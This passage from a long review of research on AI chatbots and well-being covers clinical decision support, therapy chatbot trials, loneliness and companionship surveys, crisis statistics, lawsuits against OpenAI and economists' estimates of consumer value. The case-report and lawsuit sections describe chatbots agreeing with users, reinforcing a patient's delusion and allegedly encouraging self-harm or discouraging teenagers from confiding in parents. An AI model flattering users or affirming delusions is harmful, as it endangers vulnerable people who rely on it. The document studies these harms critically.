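Professionals are better placed to use the same kind of model. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on GPT-4o. It runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on whether it detects a possible mistake. The clinician has to look at a red alert but still makes the decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

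Penda's tool avoids the two difficulties that Bean's participants had. The model reads notes written by a clinician, who knows what to record and can judge its warnings. Even so, clinicians didn't act on many of the warnings at first. Penda trained them, appointed colleagues to encourage them, and tracked how often they left red alerts unresolved. Among visits with a red alert, the share left unresolved fell from over a third to about a fifth, although the model stayed the same.

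The study provides less evidence on whether patients got better. About 4% of patients in each group later reported that they hadn't improved, and the small difference between the groups could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a real reduction in errors would be hard to see in that figure. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, worked on the study with Penda.

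### Is a purpose-built chatbot better than an ordinary one?

Few trials have compared a purpose-built therapy chatbot with an ordinary assistant. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) asked one group of adults to complete nine sessions with a therapy app called ChatMind over three weeks. A second group had nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third used neither. On the main depression questionnaire, ChatMind users improved by 0.47 standard deviations more than the group with no chatbot, and ChatGPT users improved by 0.44 more. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being.

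The trial was too small to rule out a benefit from the special design. It had 147 participants, with 44 in the ChatMind group and 60 in the ChatGPT group. A simple comparison of groups that small would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.55 SD or more, which is larger than the whole effect of either chatbot. Only 39% of the ChatMind group finished all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, so lower completion could have hidden the advantage of a better therapy. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2025) compared plain GPT-4 with a version instructed to listen supportively, but it included only 60 Afghan women in three groups.

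The ChatGPT group in Kuta's trial didn't use it the way most people do, either. The researchers told them to treat it as a therapist three times a week, for at least ten minutes, which in effect turned a general assistant into a therapy tool. Contractor and Reyes similarly had people use ChatGPT in a supervised room and then take a test. The ordinary product did well in both studies. People had a clear purpose and limited time in both, and those conditions may matter more than who wrote the prompt.

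Many of the successful designs also encourage users to do something themselves. GPT Tutor made students attempt the problem, Sunnie suggested giving a compliment or taking a walk, and women in Mexico kept up their new routines long after they had stopped opening the app. A psychologist, lecturer or clinic with knowledge of the work helped shape most of the tools. Human supervision is common but not universal. Therabot's staff and Penda's clinicians could catch mistakes, but the AI tutors in StudentBench taught without a person monitoring each lesson.

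This evidence suggests that some chatbots help because of how they are deployed rather than how they were trained. It is clearest in teaching, where researchers have varied the design and kept the model fixed. It is weaker in mental health, where nearly every trial that found a benefit compared the chatbot with a waiting list, and developers or their colleagues ran several of the trials. ChatGPT might have done just as well for the same people with the same problems, or a therapy chatbot might mainly protect the few users whom an ordinary assistant would harm. An average over a few hundred people can't reveal that kind of protection.

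To compare specialised and general chatbots, researchers could offer one group an app like Mindsurf, tell a second group to use an ordinary assistant however they liked, and follow both for six months. To detect a difference as small as the one in the deactivation experiment, they might need more than 1,500 people in each group. Angelucci and colleagues recruited nearly 2,000 women for the Mexican trial in about two months with social media advertisements, so a trial of that size is feasible. A medical chatbot designed to ask about missing symptoms might avoid the failures that Bean and colleagues observed, but nobody seems to have run a large comparison of this kind for medical advice to the public either.

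## Following users over time, and reports of severe harm

Most of the chatbot trials lasted only a few weeks, and people may fare differently after a year. To study longer periods, researchers usually follow people who decide for themselves how much to use a chatbot. If heavier users are lonelier, researchers have to work out whether the chatbot made them lonely or whether they used it more because they were already lonely.

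### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot

Folk and Dunn (2026, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey, 979 answered all four (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey, 26–30% said they had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months, such as for company or advice about a life decision.

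Repeated surveys let researchers test separately whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness and whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use. For the first test, they compare chatbot users and non-users who were equally lonely in January. If the users tend to be lonelier than the non-users by May, their chatbot use came before the change, and their loneliness in January can't account for it. For the second, they compare people who used chatbots equally in January and check whether the lonelier ones use them more by May.

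Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated by the following survey. If both effects are real, they could reinforce each other.

The second effect, however, appeared only for emotional isolation, which Folk and Dunn measured with a single question. On their broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is more stable and closer to a person's self-image, so she wouldn't expect chatbots to reshape it. That's plausible, but the second effect still depends on one survey question, so it deserves less confidence than if it had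 appeared on both measures.

Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution, but some press coverage was less cautious. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reported that people who used chatbots more came to feel less socially connected, which Folk and Dunn did not find.

As with the heavy users in Fang's trial, something else in people's lives could have caused both the chatbot use and the loneliness. Folk and Dunn checked for some sudden causes, such as moving house or becoming a parent. After a breakup, people tended to lose social connection but not to use chatbots more, so breakups probably don't explain the pattern. A gradual change in someone's health or friendships is much harder to rule out.

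The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people, in which the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 every year from 2005 to 2019. This decline began before ChatGPT was released, so a further decline today wouldn't by itself be evidence that chatbots make people talk less.

### Companionship on Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including friends, mentors and romantic partners. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 of its US users, 237 of whom also shared their chats. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

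Only 11.8% of users said companionship was their main reason for using the site, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The researchers asked about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging, and combined the answers into one well-being score. People who came mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower than people who came for other reasons (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). That difference is probably between a third and half of a standard deviation, larger than most differences in the loneliness trials.

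Overall, heavier chatbot use went with higher well-being. But the measure of intensity included how much chatbots were part of a person's daily routine and how proud the person was of using them, so cheerful, enthusiastic people may have scored high on both intensity and well-being. The association also disappeared when the analysis used people's actual chats. Among people who came for companionship, the gap in well-being was wider for those who used chatbots more intensively or confided in them more.

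All of this comes from one survey taken at one time, so it can't show whether companionship lowered anyone's well-being. People with fewer friends were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and they may have been unhappy already. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) quotes Diyi Yang, who led the research, as saying that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", but the survey doesn't support a claim that loneliness changed.

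The study gives some reason to doubt that chatbots make up for a lack of friends. If they did, chatbot companionship should have looked more beneficial among people with small social circles than among people with large ones, but the researchers found no meaningful difference.

Other surveys give mixed results on whether companion users are worse off. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Personality, the size of people's social networks and problematic use mattered more. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. These studies can't establish cause either, but they show how much the result varies with who answers the survey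 and which users the researchers compare.

### A second survey a year later

Zhang's team later followed up with its Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The first survey had 1,182 respondents, and 439 answered another about twelve months later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them a year later, and by then they tended to use them more for companionship and to tell the chatbots more about themselves.

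The evidence on well-being is weaker than the claim in the paper's subtitle that sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being". Once the researchers accounted for people's well-being at the start and their chatbot use at the end, none of the measures of early use had a significant direct association with later well-being (all estimates were −0.03 or −0.04 SD). They did find a significant indirect association, in which early use predicted later use and later use was associated with lower well-being. The indirect estimates, calculated by multiplying the strengths of those two links, were between −0.02 and −0.03 SD, which is about the difference between the 50th and 49th percentiles of well-being.

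Even that may not be an effect of the chatbot. Later use and later well-being come from the same survey, so the researchers again can't tell which affected the other in the second link. Someone who became unhappy during the year could have turned to Character.AI as a result.

The researchers also argue that reduced contact with other people mainly explains the association. People who used chatbots more intensively did spend less time with others in person. But the part of the association explained by in-person contact was −0.02 SD, while the unexplained part was −0.05 or −0.06. Only the smaller part was statistically significant, because the researchers could estimate it more precisely. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that less in-person contact accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the association. The researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, so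 they can't tell whether it had fallen.

Another problem is that 63% of the participants dropped out. Most of them had stopped taking part in any studies on Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them, which has little to do with chatbots. But people were more likely to come back if they had lower well-being at the start or had used chatbots less intensively. The researchers corrected for this statistically, as far as their data allowed.

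Together, the long-term studies suggest that lonely people seek out chatbots, but they don't establish how much chatbots add to that loneliness. On their own, these studies would be weak evidence of harm, but their results point in the same direction as those of the large French trial, in which people told to confide in AI became lonelier.

### A small group of emotional users

OpenAI can observe what its users do without relying on what they remember. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT used a language model to search more than 3 million conversations for 25 emotional signs, such as users seeking support or expressing affection, or ChatGPT calling someone by a pet name. No person read the conversations. The researchers looked mainly at Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud.

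They followed about 6,000 "power users", people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of this mode on at least one day. Even in this group, most people rarely or never showed a given sign. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations.

These were already some of the heaviest users of one feature in late 2024, so the top tenth of them is a tiny fraction of everyone who uses ChatGPT. Most of the signs of emotional use also appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how common emotional use is among all users. But it explains how emotional use can be rare overall, as in OpenAI's message counts, and still take up much of the time a few people spend with ChatGPT.

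Over three months, most power users' behaviour changed little, though some became more emotional with ChatGPT and others less. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something in users' lives had caused these changes, because the company knew little about them as people. They also surveyed 4,076 users, including a randomly chosen comparison group. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did.

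If serious harm mainly affects this small group, doctors and courts are more likely to see it than survey researchers are.

### What doctors have reported

Since 2025, psychiatrists have described patients who developed delusions during long, intense conversations with chatbots. Some came to believe that the chatbot was conscious or had revealed a great truth to them. People who are losing touch with reality need someone to challenge their beliefs, but chatbots tend to agree with users.

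One of the more detailed reports is *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), by the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and his colleagues. They treated a 26-year-old woman who had become convinced she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital with medication, but became ill again three months later.

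The logs are better evidence than a patient's memory because they show what the chatbot wrote and when. However, the woman had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, both of which can contribute to psychosis. Before her relapse, she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted the stimulant and kept using chatbots. Her doctors can reasonably conclude that the chatbot made the delusion worse, but they can't know whether she would have become psychotic without it.

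The causes are clearer in another case, which doctors in the United States reported in 2025. A 60-year-old man developed paranoia and hallucinations after replacing the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months. Blood tests confirmed bromide poisoning, a known cause of such symptoms, so the bromide almost certainly made him ill. He said he got the idea after consulting ChatGPT, but the doctors never saw that conversation and had only his account of ChatGPT's role.

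Case reports like these show that something can happen and help doctors know what to ask about. They can't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many similar cases go unreported or how many people had the same kind of conversation and stayed well. Delusions have also long drawn their content from the technology of the time, so someone who would once have heard messages in a radio or television broadcast may now find them in a chatbot. Unlike a broadcast, though, a chatbot answers the person, and its answers can make the belief more elaborate.

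*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) reports that companion users' online writing contained more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but also more expression of grief and more attention to other people. Writing about grief may be a healthy step or a sign of getting worse, so word counts are hard to interpret. In interviews with 18 users, people described emotional support and practice for social situations, along with the risks of relying on a companion too much and withdrawing from others.

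### What the lawsuits allege

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they coordinated the suits and used the same outside lawyers, and that large parts of the complaints are identical. The complaints therefore don't represent eight independent investigations that reached the same conclusion.

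Eight U.S. states suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents or friends. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the suits are based on the theory that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that this makes it reinforce their delusions.

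OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect but that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. In August 2026 it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards around suicide and sexual content. The Associated Press notes that all of the states' allegations may concern events before then. The states doubt that the new version is much safer, and in October the advocacy group Common Sense Media reported that some of the version's protections didn't work as intended.

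OpenAI also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. We can infer little from this average about the teenagers in the lawsuits. If 98 teenagers use ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and two use it for four hours, the average is still under 15 minutes.

Other governments had already sued chatbot companies. Kentucky sued Character.AI earlier in 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports that in June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and that its attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. When a group of states began investigating OpenAI that month, the company said ChatGPT directs people in difficulty to real-world help and people they trust,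 according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

There are also dozens of private lawsuits. In one, a Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that when he told ChatGPT about his delusions, it worsened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

A legal complaint sets out what one side hopes to prove, and its lawyers choose the most damaging material. It can still provide some evidence, because the other side can check any chat logs it quotes, and a trial can bring out internal documents that researchers would not otherwise see. But cases often settle before trial, without a court deciding whether the company's product caused anyone's injury.

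Even a ruling might not establish how ChatGPT affects well-being, because the states are suing under consumer protection laws, which mainly concern unfair or misleading business practices. A judge could decide that OpenAI misled people about its safety testing without estimating how many people ChatGPT had harmed.

### Why a million people in distress doesn't show a cause

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of a crisis in their conversations. In a post called *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, it reported that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so the numbers of people are:

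- suicidal planning or intent: 0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million a week
- psychosis or mania: 0.0007 × 800 million = 560,000 a week

These numbers matter a great deal for how OpenAI should design ChatGPT, because ChatGPT replied to each of those people. They don't show that ChatGPT caused any of the distress. To estimate how much it caused, we would need to know how many of the same people would have been in crisis that week without it.

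A rough attempt shows how hard this is. In US government surveys, about 1.4% of adults report having made a suicide plan in the past year. The share in any one week depends on how long such a period lasts, which the annual figure doesn't tell us:

| If a period of planning lasts | Share of people affected in a given week | Number among 800 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.03% | About 215,000 |
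| 5 weeks | 0.13% | About 1.1 million |
| 10 weeks | 0.27% | About 2.2 million |

OpenAI's 1.2 million is either several times the expected number or little more than half of it, depending on this assumption. The comparison is also difficult because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and are younger than the average adult, and because many people who are planning suicide would never mention it to a chatbot.

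A small error in the expected rate can also reverse the conclusion. If 0.14% of users would have shown these signs without ChatGPT, the excess is 0.01% of users, or 80,000 people a week. If the expected rate is 0.16%, 80,000 fewer people showed these signs than expected. Even a reliable excess wouldn't prove that ChatGPT was the cause, since people already in distress may be more likely to use it.

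The figures for psychosis have the same weakness. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia affects a little over 0.4% of adults. At that rate, 800 million people would include more than 3 million with schizophrenia. Many of them are well in any given week, so the estimate of 560,000 is not surprising, though it isn't reassuring either.

Such rare events are difficult to count. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one in 2,000 users who show no signs of psychosis, it would produce 400,000 false alarms, most of the total. It could also miss people who hide their symptoms. OpenAI acknowledged that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the numbers a lot.

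The company also reported that, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, it had reduced the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. That figure measures what ChatGPT writes, so it doesn't show whether fewer people came to harm as a result.

### People who say a chatbot helped

In 2024, the Stanford researcher Bethanie Maples and her colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. Thirty of them, or 3%, said without being asked directly that it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts.

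These reports deserve the same scrutiny as the lawsuits. The students know what they felt, but they can't know what they would have done without the chatbot. They might have called a friend or a helpline, or the feeling might have passed. The survey also included only people who were still alive and willing to answer, so it would have missed anyone for whom the conversation went badly wrong. Surveys of a product's users also tend to include more of those who like it, whereas lawsuits come mainly from people who had terrible experiences.

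Still, chatbots probably help some people in a crisis. They are available at night, they don't seem shocked, and some people will tell them things they wouldn't tell anyone else. Zhang and colleagues found suicidal thoughts in 18% of the most revealing conversations in their sample from Character.AI, a site that many people use for entertainment. An app reduced severe depression in the therapy trial in Mexico, which makes it more plausible that some of these conversations help, although that app had safeguards that Character.AI's characters may lack.

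A chatbot can also bring people closer to others. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half prepared for it with AI, and the others talked to AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the real conversation. Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

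### How an average can hide both

A chatbot could severely harm some users and greatly help others without changing average well-being. Suppose that among a million users, it pushes 100 into a crisis they would otherwise have avoided and brings 100 others out of one. If well-being falls by 3 SD in the first group and rises by 3 SD in the second, the average change is zero. If the chatbot helps 150 people instead of 100, the average rises by 0.00015 SD, which no trial could detect. Few people would think that helping the extra 50 made up for harming the other 100, especially if a better design could have protected them.

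The trials also include very few people at serious risk. If 0.07% of participants showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, the deactivation experiment, with 625 people, would have had fewer than one on average. The French trial, with more than 12,000 people, would have had about nine, split between its two groups. Researchers often exclude seriously ill people, for good ethical reasons, which lowers the numbers further. A trial can therefore find no average harm even if the claims in the lawsuits are true.

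The same arithmetic makes it hard to judge a safety measure. If a company stops its chatbot from discussing suicide at all, it will prevent some dangerous replies but may also turn away people who had nobody else to tell. Companies can find out which effect is larger much more easily than outside researchers can. They could introduce a new safeguard for a randomly chosen half of users and compare how often people in each half show signs of crisis in later weeks. With hundreds of millions of users, they could detect even a small change in a rate of 0.15%. Chat data would miss people who stopped using the product, including any who died, so the companies would also need to work with health services, with users' consent, to learn what happened to them.

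## What users say assistants are worth, and how they spend the time saved

Mood and loneliness scales can miss benefits that are obvious to users, such as finishing a complaint letter in five minutes instead of an hour. Economists look for these benefits by asking users the least money they would accept to go without AI, and by studying what people do with the time it saves.

### The price of a month without AI

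The best-known estimate comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and three other economists, whose work the Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes. In March 2026 they surveyed about 1,900 US adults who had used generative AI at least once. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum picked at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

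Someone who refuses $50 might want $51 or $5,000, so we learn little about any one person from their answer. But each person's offer was chosen at random, so the seven groups should be alike, and the share refusing each sum shows how valuations are spread across users. The economists fitted a smooth curve to these shares. The median, the sum that half of users would accept, was $11.40 a month. To get the mean, they used the curve to add up the share of users who would refuse $1, the share who would refuse $2, and so on up to $500. The mean was $124.50.

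To get a national total, they multiplied the mean by the number of users and by twelve:

115.33 million users × $124.50 a month × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

The number of users is the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64 multiplied by 56%, the share of adults in a separate survey who used generative AI. The total therefore leaves out everyone aged 65 or over.

The $172 billion estimate equals roughly half a per cent of US GDP, although GDP includes very little of it. It is also about twelve times the $14.2 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft together were estimated to earn from consumers worldwide in 2025. If the estimate is anywhere near right, users keep far more of the value than the companies collect.

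The same method gave $116 billion for July 2025, when the mean valuation was $98 and there were about 99 million users. The total had risen by $56 billion by March 2026, with about $31 billion of the increase coming from higher valuations, about $19 billion from new users, and the rest from the combination of the two. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since put the total for July 2026 at $183 billion, 58% more than a year earlier. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so all of the growth in that period came from new users. The newest users may get less from AI, the novelty may be wearing off, or such a small fall could be chance.

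### Who gets the benefit

The mean ($124.50 a month) is eleven times the median ($11.40), so a minority of users accounts for most of the $172 billion. About 12% of people refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute 0.12 × $500 = $60 of the mean, or nearly half. The half of users who value AI at less than the median contribute at most 0.5 × $11.40 = $5.70, or under 5%. Over a year, the median user values AI at about $137, while the mean is $1,494.

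The $60 could easily be too low. If the people who refused $500 would have wanted $1,000, the mean would rise by another $60.

At the other end, many users would give AI up for almost nothing. Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, shows results from an earlier round:

| Offer for a month without AI | Users who would accept it |
|---|---|
| $1 | 44.1% |
| $3 | 49.4% |
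| $7 | 53.5% |
| $20 | 57.9% |
| $55 | 71.6% |
| $150 | 72.5% |
| $400 | 87.8% |

Collis dates this survey to the end of 2024, though its mean of $98 is the figure the team later published for July 2025. Whichever date is right, 44% of users would have accepted a dollar to stop using AI. Some had probably tried a chatbot only a few times, and others may have thought a search engine would do nearly as well. A few may have wanted a break anyway, but the survey can't identify them because nobody was asked whether they would pay to stop using AI. The lowest value it could record was therefore about zero.

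In the 2026 survey, frequency of use was the strongest predictor of how much people valued AI. After the economists accounted for other differences, the median valuation was about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. People who used AI for work valued it about $9 more than those who didn't. Older users valued it more than younger ones, while income and a college degree made little difference. The small effect of income is mildly reassuring, because measuring value in dollars can give too much weight to the rich, for whom $100 is a smaller sacrifice.

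### How far to trust the answers

Nobody in these surveys had to give up AI or received any money. Collis reports that people's valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times higher when they had to go through with the deal, so the hypothetical answers were too low, whereas the usual worry is that people exaggerate. Nobody has published the same comparison for AI. The deactivation experiment on ChatGPT users used real money, but it offered only one price, $40 a week, so it can't show how many people would stop for $10 or only for $500.

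The economists recruited on Prolific, where people sign up to answer surveys for pay. They matched the sample to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, but people who volunteer for online surveys may differ in other ways, and they may answer carelessly. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, gives an example from another opt-in poll, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to a panel it had recruited at random, 3% agreed.

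Careless answers would distort this estimate a good deal. If one respondent in ten answered at random, half of that group would refuse every offer, even $500. The group's answers would then average $250 and contribute $25 of the $124.50. Random answers would also increase the number of people who accept $1. The economists removed people who answered exceptionally fast, and fewer than 0.3% failed a question that told them which box to tick. But someone could easily pass that test without thinking hard about what a month without AI would be like.

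Each person also imagines giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. Nearly half of the sample used AI for work, and some may have asked for a high price mainly because their colleagues would still have it. If so, adding up individual valuations overstates what the country would lose without AI, as it seems to for TikTok and Instagram. The economists say they haven't counted such side effects, addiction or lost skills.

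Some of these errors would raise the total and others would lower it, and nobody knows which are larger. The survey is decent evidence that a minority of users would be very sorry to lose AI, but much weaker evidence that the total is $172 billion rather than, say, $80 billion or $400 billion.

### Why so few people pay

Few people pay for AI, even though users say it is worth a lot to them. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) looked at the credit and debit card payments of 174 million US consumers. In April 2026, 2.9% of them paid for at least one product from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, and nearly all of those paid $30 a month or less. Bisaha (2026) gives a similar figure, 3% of households, in *A handful of American households pay for AI*. Since a little over half of adults use generative AI, roughly one user in twenty pays for it.

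A quarter of the Prolific sample said they had a paid plan, a higher share than Egan and colleagues found. Part of the difference is that the Prolific question covered every AI tool, not just those of four companies, and included plans paid for by an employer, which Egan and colleagues exclude. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that the Prolific sample also contained unusually keen users.

Still, users can gain a large surplus even if few of them pay, because the free versions are good. Suppose a woman uses a free assistant and would need $60 a month to give up AI. The paid version would be worth $70 a month to her and costs $20. Upgrading would add only $10 of value, so she keeps the free version, and her surplus is $60. If every company withdrew its free version, she would start paying $20 and her surplus would fall to $50. The card data would then show one more paying customer, although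 she would be worse off.

Competition widens the gap further. The Stanford question is about giving up every AI tool, but a subscriber only decides whether to pay for a particular one. If ChatGPT became expensive, most people could switch to Gemini or Claude and lose very little. Egan and colleagues found that consumers differ a lot in how much they want AI but have much weaker preferences between providers. They also found that consumers increasingly treat the services as substitutes. The researchers expect this to hold prices down and leave users with a large share of the surplus.

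It also helps to explain why subscribers leave so quickly. Over a year, the four companies kept between 20% and 45% of their paying customers. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, cites a median of 91% of revenue retained for subscription software sold to businesses, but notes that the two measures aren't directly comparable. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Gemini counts as a lost customer for OpenAI but still uses AI, and Egan and colleagues found that switching rose when companies released major new models. Other subscribers presumably went back to a free version or stopped using assistants.

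So the card data are consistent with the $172 billion estimate but don't support it, because there would also be few subscribers if AI were worth only a few dollars to most people. Payment is also a poor guide to who benefits. People earning over $200,000 are 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning under $50,000, and people under 55 are 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people. But in the Stanford survey, the value users placed on AI hardly varied with income, and older users valued it more than younger ones did.

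### What households did on their computers

Blank and colleagues used four years of browsing records from home computers, rather than survey answers, to study how using ChatGPT had changed what people did online.

A before-and-after comparison could mislead. Somebody who loses her job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend far more time online, without one causing the other. The economists needed an instrument, something that makes a household more likely to use ChatGPT but doesn't otherwise affect how its browsing changes. They chose the household's browsing in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released. They used a language model to estimate how many of the main activities on each website ChatGPT could do or help with. Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet scored high, while Facebook and Netflix scored low. Households that had spent more of their time on high-scoring sites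 had more to gain from ChatGPT, and more of them went on to use it.

The economists then compared how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 in households of the same age group, income group and area. A household one standard deviation higher on this measure was about 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024, and its leisure browsing grew by about 4% more. Its time on productive sites, such as those for study, shopping or job hunting, did not grow faster.

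If ChatGPT caused the whole 4%, and only a few extra households in every hundred had taken it up, those households must have increased their leisure browsing to about 4.5 times its previous level.

That number is very hard to believe. Its confidence interval runs from about 1.1 times to more than 18 times, so the data barely rule out no change. The method also magnifies small mistakes. If something other than ChatGPT caused half of the 4%, the estimate would fall from 4.5 times to about 2.1. For example, a household that relied on homework sites in 2021 probably had a teenager, whose habits would have changed over three years even without ChatGPT. The economists adjusted for the broad mix of websites each household used, which should remove some of this problem but perhaps not all.

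The households also used ChatGPT little. By the end of 2024, 16.3% had visited it at least once on their home computer, and it took up 0.4% of all browsing time, or about 2.5% in the households that had tried it. Some people will also have used it on their phones, which the records don't cover, but it would be surprising if such light use had more than quadrupled anyone's leisure.

The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Leisure browsing followed similar trends in households with more and less to gain from ChatGPT in the year before its release, and diverged mainly in 2024, when use grew rapidly. The browsing records also suggest that people mostly used ChatGPT to get things done. In the half-hours around a ChatGPT visit, 80% of browsing was on productive sites and under 8% on leisure sites.

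### From browsing time to efficiency

Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made productive tasks at home 76–176% more efficient. They inferred this range in several steps, because nobody timed any tasks.

Rain keeps people indoors and online, so rainy days show how they divide extra browsing time. When total browsing rises by 10%, leisure browsing rises by about 14% and productive browsing by about 9%. Going by that pattern, households whose leisure browsing had grown to 4.5 times its old level should have nearly tripled their productive browsing too, but it hardly changed. The economists infer that these households got more done in the same amount of time because ChatGPT had made each task quicker.

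The calculation starts from the 4.5, so it has all of that number's problems. If leisure browsing had grown by only 11%, about the bottom of the confidence interval, the simplest version of the formula would give an efficiency gain of 6%. The claim that productive time stayed the same is also shaky, because the estimate is so imprecise that productive time could have fallen by about 60% or almost tripled.

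The answer also depends on assumptions about how people trade one use of time against another, and on whether ChatGPT made leisure more efficient too. The economists' alternative estimates range from 1% to 176%, and they find 76–176% the most plausible. These are "scaled" gains, which count only a fraction of the true speed-up. Without the scaling, their assumed values imply that household tasks become more than twenty times faster. That can't be right for the average thing people do online, though it might be for some tasks. The economists give the example of a leaking tap, where ChatGPT could replace half an hour of forums and videos with an answer in under two minutes.

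ChatGPT may well save people time at home, for example when they fill in a form or compare two dishwashers, but the study provides weak evidence of how much.

### Is more leisure online a gain?

In the estimates, total browsing rises to about 3.5 times its old level, with no fall in productive browsing. This doesn't quite fit the natural interpretation that ChatGPT gave people free time and they spent it on things they enjoy. If people had moved an hour from online chores to games, productive browsing would have fallen by an hour and total browsing would have stayed the same. The extra hours must have come from time the browsing records don't cover.

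The value of the extra leisure depends heavily on where the time came from. If ChatGPT also speeds up chores away from the computer, such as planning meals or diagnosing a boiler fault, the extra leisure is probably a real gain. If people only moved their leisure from their phones to their computers, little has changed. If the hours came out of sleep or evenings with friends, people may be worse off. That last possibility is plausible, because people who gave up AI for two weeks saw others more often.

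Among the leisure categories, only games clearly gained share, by about 10 percentage points of browsing time. The estimated change for social media was small and could easily be zero. More time on Facebook, the largest leisure site in the records, would be a doubtful benefit, because people who left it in an earlier experiment felt slightly better. We can't tell from browsing records whether people enjoyed games with friends or played to avoid them.

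To find out whether the time saved improves well-being, researchers would have to measure time use on all devices and offline, and ask the same people how they felt. Adding a time-use diary to one of the deactivation experiments would provide much of this data. Until then, more leisure on a home computer is at best weak evidence of higher well-being.

### What people say about their own lives and about society

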